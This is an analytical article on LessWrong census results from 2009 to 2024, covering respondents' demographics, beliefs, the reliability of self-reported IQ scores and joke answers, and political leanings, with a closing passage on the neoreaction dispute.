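About one in seven women who took the survey in 2014 was transgender, compared with 14 of 32 in 2024. These numbers are small. Transgender women made up 5.1% of all respondents in 2024, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, but even the bottom of that range is above the 2014 figure. Another 3.7% of respondents in 2024 were non-binary and 0.7% were transgender men. The 91.6% who were male at birth include the transgender women, so the share who called themselves men was lower, at 81.3%.

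Non-Hispanic white people fell from 93.7% of respondents in 2009 to 77.9% in 2024. The next largest groups in 2024 were East Asians (4.8%), people from the Indian subcontinent (3.7%) and white Hispanics (3.7%). Only four respondents were Black. Screwtape commented that LessWrong looks vaguely like a computer science PhD programme. Comparing these figures with the American population would be a mistake, because half of the respondents live outside the United States.

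In 2024, 49.3% of respondents were in the United States, down from 54.9% in 2012, a drop that could be due to chance. The next largest groups were in the United Kingdom (6.9%), Canada (6.6%), Germany (5.8%) and France (4.4%). When Alexander adjusted the 2012 numbers for population, Finland came first, though it had only 15 respondents. That was one for every 367,000 inhabitants, compared with one for every 484,000 in the United States.

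### Relationships and money

Most respondents prefer monogamy, although outsiders often associate rationalists with polyamory, the practice of having several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. In 2024, 55.1% preferred monogamy, 20.4% preferred polyamory and 24.5% had no preference or weren't sure. The share preferring polyamory has grown from about 13% in 2011 and 2012, mostly as the undecided share shrank.

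Far fewer respondents have more than one partner than would prefer to. Of the 270 people who gave a number of partners in 2024, 15 (5.6%) had more than one and 43% had none. In 2012, 4.5% had more than one.

Some of the other changes are to be expected in an older group. The married share rose from 17.6% in 2009 to 26.8% in 2024, but the share without children fell only slightly, from 88% in 2012 to 83% in 2024. Age is a less obvious explanation for the fall in the share who called themselves heterosexual, from 80.7% in 2012 to 69.9% in 2024. Nearly all of that fall came after the 2022 census, when the share was still 80.1%, and the mix of respondents was also changing over those two years.

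Income is the clearest example of an answer affected by respondents' age. The mean was $50,913 in 2012, $64,579 in 2016 and $119,235 in the 2022 census. The last figure baffled Screwtape, who guessed in *2022 Survey Results* that the bigger surveys had included more ordinary incomes to offset the high ones. A small sample makes the mean less stable, so it can be far too high or far too low, but it doesn't tend to raise it. The mean then fell to $91,983 in 2023 and rose to $127,570 in 2024, when only 153 people answered and the margin of error was about $39,000 either way.

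Median income was $35,000 in 2012, then $70,000, $60,000 and $65,000 in the three recent censuses. American prices rose by a little over a third between 2012 and 2024, making $35,000 equivalent to about $48,000, so the real increase was roughly a third. Screwtape thought age was the most likely reason, and cited their own move from being a student with a part-time IT job paying under $20,000 in 2012 to being a software engineer in a big city ten years later. With half as many students in the sample, the median would have risen even if no job paid any better. Screwtape didn't control for age, so the published figures don't show how much of the increase it explains.

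### How people found LessWrong

Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is the forum's most successful advertisement. It rewrites J. K. Rowling's story around a Harry who investigates magic scientifically. Yudkowsky published it under the pen name Less Wrong and finished it in 2015.

| How respondents first heard of LessWrong | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
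| HPMOR | 22.1% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Alexander's blog | – | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| There since *Overcoming Bias* | 22.4% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 7.7% |

(*Overcoming Bias* is the blog where Yudkowsky published many of his essays before LessWrong existed.)

HPMOR kept bringing people into the community after the novel was finished. In 2023 Screwtape removed everyone who had been in the community for more than five years, and HPMOR still came first, with 21.5% against 18.5% for Alexander's blog. Screwtape thinks that the novel reached people who would never have come across an economics professor's blog, and that by now it has reached most of those it can.

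The 2024 results gave some support to this. Among people who had joined within the past year, Alexander's blog came first with 21.4% and HPMOR second with 19%. Screwtape suggested that the era of HPMOR might be ending. But those percentages represent only nine and eight people. They also imply a total of 42 newcomers, while only 26 respondents said they had been around for a year or less. Perhaps the count included people who had left that question blank. HPMOR's overall share fell from 28.5% to 21.9%, which is better evidence, though the drop is only just larger than chance would produce.

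These answers also depend on people's memories of a single moment, and some can't be right. In 2023, four respondents said they had been in the community for five years or less but also said they had been there since *Overcoming Bias*, which would mean at least 14 years.

### Religion and ethics

Most respondents grew up in religious homes but are no longer religious. In 2024, 63% described their families as theist, either committed or lukewarm, but only 9% described themselves that way. Atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual made up 64.4% of respondents, spiritual atheists 13.5% and agnostics 10.9%. Of the 127 people who answered a later question asking religious respondents which faith they practised, 83 chose "Not religious, but I wanted to click a button".

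Respondents have become less firmly irreligious. Atheists who weren't spiritual made up 81.7% of respondents in 2009, 74.3% in 2012 and 67.1% in 2023, and their share fell again in 2024. The average probability respondents gave for God's existence rose from 4.2% in 2009 to 6% in 2012 and 14.2% in 2024. The median only rose from 0% to 1%, so the change comes mainly from a minority who take the idea seriously. In 2012, three quarters of respondents put the probability at 1% or less, while in 2024 a quarter put it at 20% or more. The increase is too large to be chance, but it could still reflect a change in who answers. The blog's readers appear somewhat more religious than census respondents, with 77% counted as not religious, although the two surveys categorize belief differently.

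Respondents' moral views have changed little. In 2024, 61.8% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. Another 14.6% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 7.9% chose deontology, which starts from duties and rules. The consequentialist share was between 61% and 64% in the 2011 and 2012 surveys and in all three recent censuses. It was 73.4% in 2009, but that year's survey didn't list virtue ethics as an option, and five people wrote it in and complained.

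### Many worlds, simulations and frozen bodies

Since 2009, respondents have also given probabilities for a set of unusual claims that were popular topics on the early forum. The table shows the median answers, in per cent.

| Claim | 2009 | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The many-worlds interpretation is correct | 65 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| We live in a computer simulation | 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
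| Someone alive today will live to 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| An average person frozen today will be revived | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Humans are warming the climate significantly | 80 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 95 |

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky argued for it in the Sequences. Alexander found in *Survey Results* that people who had been in the community longer and had read more of the early essays were more likely to believe it. He had tested a couple of hundred correlations that year and warned that some would look significant by chance, but the link between time in the community and belief in many worlds appeared in both 2011 and 2012.

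Knowledge of physics seems to matter less. In 2012 Alexander compared people who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, with those who couldn't. The first group gave many worlds an average probability of 54.3% and the second 51.3%, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The essays may have persuaded people, or those who already agreed may have been more likely to stay. The median probability for many worlds has fallen from 65% to 50%, even though 41% of respondents in 2024 had read nearly all of the Sequences, compared with about a quarter in 2012. Under either explanation one would expect more reading to go with stronger belief, so something else must be lowering the median.

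The small share of women also affects the averages. In 2012, men gave a 24.3% chance that somebody now living would reach the age of 1,000, and women gave 10.5%. With equal numbers of men and women, the average would have been about 17%. Alexander found a similar gap between men and women on the other science-fiction questions but none on religion.

Estimates of the chance that cryonics will work have changed less than any other item in the table. The median has stayed at or near 10% through fifteen years of technical change and a doubling of the typical income. The estimates have no consistent relation to time in the community. Long-standing members were more optimistic than others in 2009, less optimistic in 2011 and no different in 2012.

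Few respondents have signed up for cryonics. In 2009 Alexander remarked that it seemed to have overwhelming support whenever anyone brought it up, but only three of the 164 people who answered (about 2%) had signed up. By 2024 the share had risen to 5%. Another 36% were still considering it, and 19.5% wanted to sign up but hadn't got around to it. Andy McKenzie's 2024 analysis of the previous year's census, listed in LessWrong's index of survey posts, found that people's estimates of the chance that cryonics would work were only weakly associated with their interest in being frozen.

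## Do people answer truthfully, and are the reported IQ scores credible?

Nobody checks the answers people give in the census. Some of the 13 people who said in 2024 that they had arranged to be frozen could have been joking, and some of those who reported an IQ of 140 could have been overstating it. Joke answers distort the results most when a group is small, and inflated scores can raise the average for the whole survey.

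### Lizardmen, a hippopotamus and the flat Earth

In 2013 Public Policy Polling asked Americans whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. Four per cent said yes and another 7% weren't sure. In Slate Star Codex's *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013), Alexander thought it plausible that the whole 4% answered insincerely. He compared some of them to people who give their nationality as "Martian" in psychology experiments.

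In *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, Alexander proposed adding a control question too silly for anyone to believe, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtracting the share who say yes from the other results. In the poll he discussed, 13% called Obama the Anti-Christ. Subtracting 4% leaves 9% who more or less meant it.

Screwtape has put a trap question like this in each recent census, and the hippopotamus question is one of them. The census asks respondents how probable the claim is, from 0 to 100%.

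| Census | Claim | People answering | Mean | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Reptilian people secretly control the world | 163 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2023 | Barack Obama is a hippopotamus | 513 | 0.9% | about 100% |
| 2024 | The Earth is flat | 246 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

In 2023, two people were almost certain about the hippopotamus and a third answered 69.42%, and these three answers account for more than half of the mean. In 2024, only four people put the chance of a flat Earth above 1%. Screwtape concludes that anyone above that threshold is "just trolling or wrong".

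By this measure the census attracts far fewer jokers than the telephone poll did, but the two formats differ. A joker on the phone could only say yes, whereas the census asks for a probability, and an answer of 2% could come from a joker or from an earnest person who thinks that nothing is certain. In 2022 Screwtape expected the trolls to stand out and chose 1% as the cutoff in advance, but the answers trailed off smoothly, with clusters at 5%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down.

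The people above the cutoff also gave normal-looking answers to other questions. Their views on cryonics and the simulation hypothesis varied, though very few were sceptics about religion or the supernatural. One named "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", an essay from the Sequences, as the most important lesson they had learned. Another, in row 99 of the spreadsheet, had such varied tastes and politics that Screwtape wrote them a thank-you letter in *2022 Survey Results*. After reading the answers, Screwtape doubted that these people were just trolls.

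Carelessness is easier to detect. The 2024 form asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, and told people to give the obvious answer so that Screwtape could exclude anyone who didn't follow instructions. Of 261 people, 255 wrote 50. Two wrote numbers just under 50, perhaps allowing for a coin that lands on its edge, and four wrote 0.5. Those four presumably meant a half, but if someone answers other questions the same way, a 90% belief in global warming will be recorded as 0.9%.

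A check like this misses other mistakes. One respondent in 2023 claimed to have been in the community for 2,019 years, which Screwtape took to mean since 2019 and changed to four. In 2024 somebody guessed that Tokyo has 25 billion railway stations, and Screwtape removed the answer before recalculating the mean.

The form ends by asking whether people have answered honestly and accurately. Everyone who answered this question said yes in 2022 (179 people), 2023 (509) and 2024 (258). The question can't identify liars, since they would also say yes, and Screwtape treats it as a running joke.

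### Why rare groups suffer most

Suppose a share p of respondents really belong to some group, and a share f of all respondents, members or not, give the wrong answer when asked about it. The share who claim to belong is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If half of the respondents belong to a group, the errors cancel and the result is still 50%, whatever f is. If the group is rare, almost all the errors come from outsiders wrongly saying yes, because outsiders far outnumber members. *Lizardmen are Not Constant*, a primer on survey data, gives the example of a public online poll in which 40 of 1,000 people say the Earth is flat, although only 0.5% of people believe it. An error rate of 3.5% is enough to produce that result, and only about five of the 40 would be real flat-Earthers.

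The primer's main point is that the rate of bogus answers varies widely between surveys and questions, so subtracting 4% from everything would be a mistake. For example, 13 people said they had signed up for cryonics. At the telephone poll's rate of 4%, about ten of them would be false cases, but at the rate of near-certain hippopotamus believers (two in 513), only one would be. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, because cryonics is a familiar topic in this community and claiming to have signed up isn't much of a joke.

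Even the lower rate of false answers is too high for estimating the size of small groups. In 2023, one of 444 people reported having donated a kidney to a stranger. Two false claims would be unsurprising among 444 people, so this answer is no evidence of how common such donors are. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys*, an essay on gwern.net, warns that when an answer is rare enough, most or all of the people who give it may be lying, lazy or crazy.

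False answers can also make rare traits appear to go together. Suppose ten people in a survey of 1,000 say yes to every strange question, and 1% of the rest have each of two unrelated traits. About 20 people will claim the first trait, and ten of those will also claim the second. Half of the people with one trait then seem to have the other, compared with 1% of everyone else. Something like this may have happened in 2022, when all three people who chose "Christian (other non-Protestant)" also put the chance of reptilian rulers at 1% or more. Screwtape warned readers not to conclude anything about Christians from this result.

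### The IQ scores

The longest-running dispute about truthfulness is over intelligence. IQ tests are usually scaled to a population mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Respondents to the 2024 census reported a mean IQ of 137.4, about two and a half standard deviations above average. Only about one person in 160 scores that high.

Since 2012 the form has also asked for scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance tests. The SAT is scored out of 1,600 (2,400 between 2005 and 2016) and the ACT out of 36. In this table, the 2014 IQ figure comes from a forum post, *The average rationalist IQ is about 122*, and that year's SAT figure comes from Alexander's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. A dash marks a missing figure.

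| Census | Mean IQ | People giving an IQ | Mean SAT (of 1,600) | Mean ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 145.9 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 140 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 138.7 | 382 | 1,486 | 32.7 |
| 2013 | 138.2 | 506 | 1,474 | 32.8 |
| 2014 | 138.3 | – | 1,446 | – |
| 2022 | 136.8 | 46 | 1,496 | 33.7 |
| 2023 | 135.4 | 137 | 1,499 | 33.1 |
| 2024 | 137.4 | 66 | 1,493 | 33.4 |

Screwtape also charted the 2016 scores, which were slightly higher than those from 2023. After the 2012 survey, one forum user calculated that LessWrong had lost 7.18 IQ points in 3.7 years. Another replied that nobody should be alarmed when an unreliable number moves closer to its likely true value. The recent changes are even less meaningful, because the 2024 mean has a margin of sampling error of nearly three points. The 2022 scores have twice the spread of those from other recent years, and their mean is below their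 median. A single answer of zero would explain both, and without it the mean would be about 140.

In 2024, 66 of the 279 respondents (24%) gave an IQ, down from about a third in 2012. People are probably keener to share a score they are proud of, and schools are more likely to test children who seem gifted. If the other 213 people had an average IQ of 120 (an invented figure), the average for all respondents would be 124, even if everyone who reported a score was telling the truth.

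The scores may also be inaccurate. In the 2024 survey, half of the people who gave their age when tested had been 18 or younger, and a quarter had been 11 or younger, when scores are less stable. Some people rely on free online tests that inflate their scores, and others misremember their results. Alternatively, the scores may be roughly right because a forum of long essays about statistics and reasoning attracts unusually able people.

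### Alexander's checks

Alexander responded to the complaints by collecting other evidence. In *2012 Survey Results*, he compared four measures of the respondents' average IQ. Their self-reported scores averaged 139. A conversion website put the average at 144 based on their SAT scores, and their ACT scores gave 143. On iqtest.dk, a free online test, 378 people averaged 126. Alexander trusted that test least, because its results had no significant correlation with SAT scores and people complained that it worked oddly. But even the lowest measure was well above 100, so he concluded that the true average was in the 130s.

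A year later he asked which test people had taken. He counted a test as reputable if it was well known, was given by a psychologist, school or hospital, or was a supervised exam for the high-IQ society Mensa. The 101 people who had taken a reputable test after the age of 15 averaged 139, about the same as the other respondents. When he removed the Mensa tests in case they scored people too high, the average fell to 138. He said that the numbers had held up against every challenge and that readers should presume them accurate. In 2014 the roughly 150 people who named tests of this quality averaged 140.

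These checks make it unlikely that bad online tests explain the LessWrong figure. They don't account for people who gave no score, and they still depend on respondents remembering their scores and reporting them honestly. The SAT comparison seemed to address the honesty problem, because someone who invented an IQ would be unlikely to invent a matching SAT score.

Critics on the forum replied that the match was an accident. A rescaling of the SAT in the mid-1990s meant that the same score indicated less ability than before, and Alexander was using a conversion table from before the change. With modern figures, the respondents' SAT scores implied an IQ just under 130. One critic split the 2013 scores by age. The 81 people aged 36 or over, who had probably taken the old test, averaged 1,437, while the 217 aged 30 or under averaged 1,491. Alexander answered that the older group's scores still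 implied an IQ of 140. He couldn't find a conversion he trusted for the younger group, and the ones he had found implied an absurd 151.

### Alexander's second thoughts

In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, Alexander accepted that the conversion from SAT scores to IQ had been wrong. The table was out of date, and it matched percentiles directly, so someone in the top 1% on the SAT got an IQ in the top 1%. The two tests measure somewhat different abilities and correlate at only 0.8 to 0.85, so people selected for a very high score on one will usually score closer to average on the other. An updated table by Sebastian Jensen cut the IQ implied by the 2014 SAT scores from 140 to 132.

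Alexander also had new evidence from Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking, who had given cognitive tests to about 3,700 people and asked them for their past scores. The scores they reported could then be compared with how they performed on the tests.

| Group in the Clearer Thinking survey | Mean IQ on Greenberg's tests |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 110 |
| Reported a past IQ score | 114 |
| Remembered their SAT score | 116 |
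| Took the SAT but forgot the score | 104 |
| Never took the SAT | 110 |

The people who reported a past IQ claimed an average of 131 but averaged 114 on Greenberg's tests. The whole group averaged 110 on the tests, so only four points of the gap between 131 and 110 arose because higher scorers were more likely to report an IQ. The claimed IQs had a correlation of 0.54 with the test results, so they were a rough guide to who scored higher than whom, even though they were too high on average. Among people who claimed more than 140, the correlation was about zero.

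Alexander concluded that even official tests can't measure IQs above about 135, and that analysts should count any higher score as 135. This would lower the 2024 census mean to at most 134, since a quarter of the scores were 130 or lower. His final guess for LessWrong was lower, about 128, partly because an estimate based on respondents' education was lower than the one based on their SAT scores.

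### How far down should the estimate go?

*The average rationalist IQ is about 122* uses the same evidence to argue for a larger reduction in the reported IQ. The median SAT score in 2014 was 1,490, which is 2.42 standard deviations above average. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.8 between SAT scores and IQ gives 1.93 standard deviations, or an IQ of 129. The post subtracts six points because people who remember their SAT scores did that much better than average on Greenberg's tests, which leaves 123. A second estimate takes the reported IQ of 138 and subtracts the 17 points by which Greenberg's respondents exaggerated, which gives 121.

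In the replies, several people objected to multiplying by 0.8. That step would be right if LessWrong had selected people for their SAT scores, some of which were high by luck. If the forum instead attracts people with high general ability, which raises both scores, there is no reason to expect their IQs to be closer to average than their SATs. Without that step, the estimate is 136, or 130 after the six-point deduction. One critic added that if the forum selected only for IQ, the correction would go the other way, giving an estimate of 145, or 3.03 standard deviations above average.

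The post's author responded by applying the critic's reasoning to height. Respondents are 1.85 standard deviations taller than average, and height has a correlation of about 0.2 with IQ, so the same reasoning would put their IQ 9.25 standard deviations above average, which is impossible. The critic replied that this only proves that LessWrong doesn't select purely for IQ, since most respondents are men and men are taller. Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about how people come to join LessWrong, and the scores alone can't settle that.

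Another commenter doubted Greenberg's scale because Greenberg had assumed that the people who took the tests were as able as people in general with the same level of education. The commenter proposed comparing the paid online workers in the sample with the people who came through Greenberg's social network. If graduates in the two groups scored differently, they couldn't both match graduates in general.

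The 17-point deduction is also questionable because about half of Greenberg's sample were paid online workers, and Alexander suspected that many people in the sample had taken poor internet tests. LessWrong respondents who named official tests reported scores only about ten points above what their SATs predicted. The post finds an average near 122 across surveys, but this adds little support because the reported mean is always about 138, and subtracting 17 from that always gives about 121.

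The recent SAT scores are better evidence than the recent IQ scores because fewer people seem to have withheld them. In 2024, 73 people gave a score out of 1,600 and 34 gave one out of 2,400, while 135 respondents lived in the United States. If these scores all came from different people, all of them American, nearly four in five American respondents reported one, so the results would be less skewed by people reporting only scores they were proud of. Half of the scores out of 1,600 were 1,520 or higher. They don't convert neatly to IQ, though, because they come from versions of the test taken decades apart, and a quarter of them were within 40 points of the maximum.

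Reported means of 135 to 140 are therefore too high to quote as the average IQ of respondents, let alone of rationalists. The people who report scores are still, on average, well above the general population, since even the largest correction to the 2014 scores leaves them at about 121. Alexander said that in future he would either cap reported scores or subtract 10 to 15 points from them. Subtracting that much from the 2024 census average gives between 122 and 127.

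## What are respondents' politics, and what is disputed about them?

The census asks people which political label fits them best. Of the 258 people who answered in 2024, 36.4% chose liberal, 27.5% libertarian and 17.8% social democrat. Another 5.0% chose conservative and 1.2% reactionary. The rest were greens, socialists, anarchists and a few smaller groups.

Libertarians want the state to do much less in the economy and in people's private lives. Social democrats want a market economy with high taxes and a generous welfare state. The table combines social democrats with socialists because the early censuses offered only one of the two labels, while the recent ones offer both. A dash means the label was not an option in that year's main question.

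| Census | Liberal | Libertarian | Socialist or social democrat | Conservative | Reactionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 38.4% | 45% | 12.3% | 4.3% | – |
| 2011 | 34.5% | 32.3% | 26.6% | 2.8% | – |
| 2012 | 36.0% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 3.0% | – |
| 2013 | 35.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 3.9% | – |
| 2014 | 27.7% | 25.2% | 38.9% | 4.5% | – |
| 2022 | 27.3% | 33.9% | 23.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 32.3% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
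| 2024 | 36.4% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

In each of these years, conservatives made up 5% or less of respondents, libertarians at least a quarter, and liberals, socialists and social democrats together at least half.

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, at 45%. By 2011 their share had fallen to 32.3%, and the socialists' share had more than doubled. Only about 140 people answered the question in 2009, but the fall is still larger than chance would normally produce. Many of the forum's first users came from *Overcoming Bias*, which leaned libertarian, and by 2011 the census had more than six times as many respondents as in 2009. One user who analysed the 2011 answers found that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist. Karma and reading the Sequences had no clear link with either label, so the difference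 seems to come from when people arrived rather than what they learned on the forum.

Another user, a libertarian socialist, attributed part of the change to the examples that the 2011 form gave for each label. These made it clear that "libertarian" meant the American free-market kind, so this user chose "socialist", but would have chosen "libertarian" from a list without examples.

### How the options change the result

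In 2014 Alexander renamed the "socialist" option "social democratic" but kept its description. Its share rose from 30.7% to 38.9%, while the liberal share fell from 35.5% to 27.7%. Their combined share barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.6%. Apparently about 8% of respondents already agreed with the description but didn't want to call themselves socialists, so the liberal share fell because of the new label and not because respondents' politics changed.

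The 2012 census is an even better test because it asked the same people three versions of the question. Someone had suggested replacing the old list of labels, but Alexander was reluctant because he would be unable to say whether the forum had become more liberal since the last survey. Another user proposed asking both the old question and the new one. Alexander did so, and added a third that allowed much more specific answers.

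| Label chosen in 2012 | Original question | Alternative question | Detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 36.0% | – | – |
| Progressive | – | 36.3% | 8.3% |
| Socialist | 27.5% | – | 5.6% |
| Social democrat | – | – | 6.8% |
| Libertarian | 30.3% | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| Left-libertarian | – | – | 8.6% |
| Conservative | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Reactionary | – | 2.5% | – |

Writers can describe the same respondents as 30% or 8% libertarian, depending on which question they cite. The 8% comes from the more detailed question, and rises to 16% if left-libertarians are included. Many of those who chose "libertarian" only on the simpler question presumably preferred labels such as "pragmatist" (7.2%) when the detailed question offered them.

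Screwtape suspected that a similar effect had put libertarians first in 2022. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the form mistakenly let people write in their own answer under "Other". Screwtape thought these write-ins had drawn responses away from the liberals, and took the liberals' return to first place in 2023 as confirmation.

The numbers don't support this explanation very well. Only ten people chose "Other" in 2022, and if all ten had chosen "liberal", libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55. Screwtape thought the write-ins had reduced the count of social democrats most, but social democrats were almost as rare in 2024, when the main question had no write-ins. Chance is a simpler explanation. Libertarians led by less than seven points, and with 165 people answering, the margin of error on that lead is about 12 points.

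The main question also has no option for centrists. In 2023, a separate question asked people to describe their politics in a few words, and 17 wrote some version of "centrist" and 16 wrote "none". In 2024, "classical liberal" and "social liberal" were common answers to that question. Classical liberals favour free markets and social liberals accept more redistribution, but both could reasonably choose "liberal" from the list.

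"Liberal" also changes meaning between countries. American liberals are on the centre-left, while Australia's Liberal Party is the country's main centre-right party. The early censuses described each label, but the recent ones don't, and half of the respondents live outside the United States. Screwtape charted the Americans separately and found a larger share of social democrats and a smaller share of libertarians than among respondents as a whole. Screwtape had expected the reverse, and so checked whether the filter was mistakenly selecting everyone except Americans.

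### Parties and voting

Party membership is easier to interpret than a political label, though it covers only Americans. Of the 781 people who answered the party question in 2013, 28.9% were Democrats, 7.4% were Republicans, 4.0% belonged to the Libertarian Party and 57.2% hadn't registered with any party. That year, 437 people worldwide called themselves libertarians, but only 31 belonged to the Libertarian Party.

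*2022 Survey Results* reports the same questions twice, under politics and under "bonus" questions, and the two sets of figures conflict.

| 2022 answer | Politics section | Bonus section |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 36 (67.9%) | 36 (54.5%) |
| Republican Party | 2 (3.8%) | 7 (10.6%) |
| Libertarian Party | – | 1 (1.5%) |
| Independent | 4 (7.5%) | – |
| Other party | 2 (3.8%) | 1 (1.5%) |
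| No party | 9 (17.0%) | 21 (31.8%) |
| Voted | 40 (24.5%) | 123 (75.5%) |
| Did not vote | 123 (75.5%) | 40 (24.5%) |

The voting figures in the politics section are almost certainly reversed. About two thirds of respondents to the 2013 census said they had voted, as did 78.3% in 2024, which is consistent with 75.5% having voted, not 24.5%.

It is less clear which party figures are correct. The bonus section's voting figures are right, and its Republican share is close to the 10% among the blog's readers in 2025, but neither fact proves that its party figures are correct. Both versions show a Democratic majority. Republicans made up between 4% and 11%, far below the 26% in the General Social Survey.

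### Opinions on single issues

Several censuses have also asked people to rate their views on particular issues from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows how readers of Alexander's blog answered some of the same questions in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017).

| Issue | Meaning of 5 | 2013 census | 2014 census | 2022 census | Blog, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Pro-choice | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | – |
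| Immigration | More open | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Basic income | Strongly in favour | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | – |
| Feminism | Very favourable | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Minimum wage | Should be higher | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Taxes | Should be higher | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | – |
| "Human biodiversity" | Very favourable | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The middle of the scale is 3, so the average respondent strongly supports abortion rights and open immigration, and is close to neutral on taxes. Respondents like a basic income, a regular and unconditional state payment to everyone, much better than higher taxes. Higher taxes are the obvious way to pay for it, although some supporters would rather abolish other benefits.

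The wording of the scales also matters a little. The low end of the minimum-wage scale is "Should be lower or eliminated" on the blog's form, *SSC Survey*, while the 2022 census described it only as lower. A libertarian who wants no minimum wage would probably pick 1, the low end, on both forms, but someone who wants a small cut might not pick it on both.

Between 2014 and 2022, the averages for taxes and the minimum wage each fell by about 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so respondents in 2022 were more sceptical of both than those in 2014. This fits the high share of libertarians in 2022, though both results may only reflect who took that small census.

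Answers to other questions show the same mixture of social liberalism and suspicion of the state. In 2012, 476 people reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online test that runs from −10 to 10 on two scales. Their average on the libertarian-to-authoritarian scale was −5, well towards the libertarian end. On the economic scale, where negative scores are left-wing, the median was −3.4 and three quarters of people scored −0.3 or lower. These scores depend on where the test's designers put the centre, but they suggest that many people who chose "libertarian" that year were keener on personal freedom than on unregulated markets. In 2024, 61% of the people who answered wanted power to be more dispersed, while 8% wanted it more centralised.

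Respondents are divided on recent cultural disputes. In 2023 a user called tailcalled supplied a set of statements for respondents to agree or disagree with on a scale from 1 to 5. "Academia has been taken over by a woke culture which suppresses dissent" averaged 3.2, and a statement that pay and job figures show there is still a lot of sexism averaged 2.8. The middle half of the answers ran from 2 to 4 for both.

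Respondents' views on different issues also tend to correlate along the usual partisan lines. In 2014, support for higher taxes had a correlation of 0.59 with support for a higher minimum wage and 0.41 with a favourable view of feminism. The write-up of the 2013 results reported a similar pattern and described the community as "doing terribly" at avoiding partisan politics.

### Blog readers and effective altruists

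The readers of Alexander's blog are also somewhat left of centre. In 2017 they rated themselves 4.55 on average on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). The midpoint of that scale is 5.5, as Slate Star Codex pointed out, so the average reader was about one point to the left. They gave Donald Trump, then newly in office, 1.7 out of 5.

Trump has since become slightly more popular with respondents. The share of Astral Codex Ten readers who rated him favourably (4 or 5 out of 5) rose from 4.3% in the 2024 survey to 7.4% in the 2025 one. Each survey had nearly 6,000 respondents, so the rise is too large to be due to chance, but 7.4% is still far below the share of the national vote he had just won, which was about half.

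Effective altruists are further left than LessWrong census respondents, and a far smaller share of them are libertarians. In the 2024 EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. A further 7.3% chose "libertarian", about a quarter of the share in that year's LessWrong census.

Some of that gap comes from the answer options. The EA Survey offers "centre" and "centre-left", while census respondents who dislike both big government and the political right may find that only "libertarian" fits. When the 2014 census offered a longer list, the share choosing "libertarian" fell from 25.2% to 10.9%, much closer to the EA Survey's figure, and another 12.8% chose "left-libertarian".

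The EA Survey can also follow individuals over time, which the published census results can't. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of effective altruists on the left fell, while the centre-left grew. One reader suspected that leftists had quit the movement over its recent scandals. The survey's organisers checked by matching people who had logged in or given the same email address both times. They couldn't find 77% of the 2022 leftists in the 2024 data, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre, so leftists were only slightly more likely to be missing.

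Another explanation, which seems to account for much of the change, is that people who stayed described their politics differently. Of the 228 leftists whose responses the organisers could match across surveys, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left, while only seven of 292 people on the centre-left had moved to the left. Without a similar analysis, nobody can tell whether the libertarians in the 2022 census had changed their minds by 2023 or just hadn't filled in that year's survey.

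### The dispute over neoreaction

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement that formed around a group of blogs in the late 2000s. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and argued that a chief executive with full powers should run a country like a company. Some of the movement's followers believe in "human biodiversity", the idea that races differ genetically in ways that matter socially, such as in average intelligence. Critics consider the phrase a euphemism for scientific racism.

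Several writers have linked the rationalists to neoreaction. Cade Metz's New York Times article on Alexander's blog, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), presented the blog as a place where influential people in technology came across a wide range of ideas, including neoreaction. Elizabeth Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) discusses Yudkowsky alongside Yarvin and Nick Land, a neoreactionary philosopher. Other critics call the community right-wing, or a gateway to neoreaction.

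Defenders usually cite the surveys in response. The table shows how many people chose a reactionary label in each census that offered one, and how many chose "conservative" in the same question. The label was "neoreactionary" in 2014 and "reactionary" in the other years.

| Census | Reactionaries | Share | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 30 | 2.5% | 24 |
| 2013 | 40 | 2.4% | 16 |
| 2014 | 29 | 1.9% | 23 |
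| 2022 | 3 | 1.8% | 3 |
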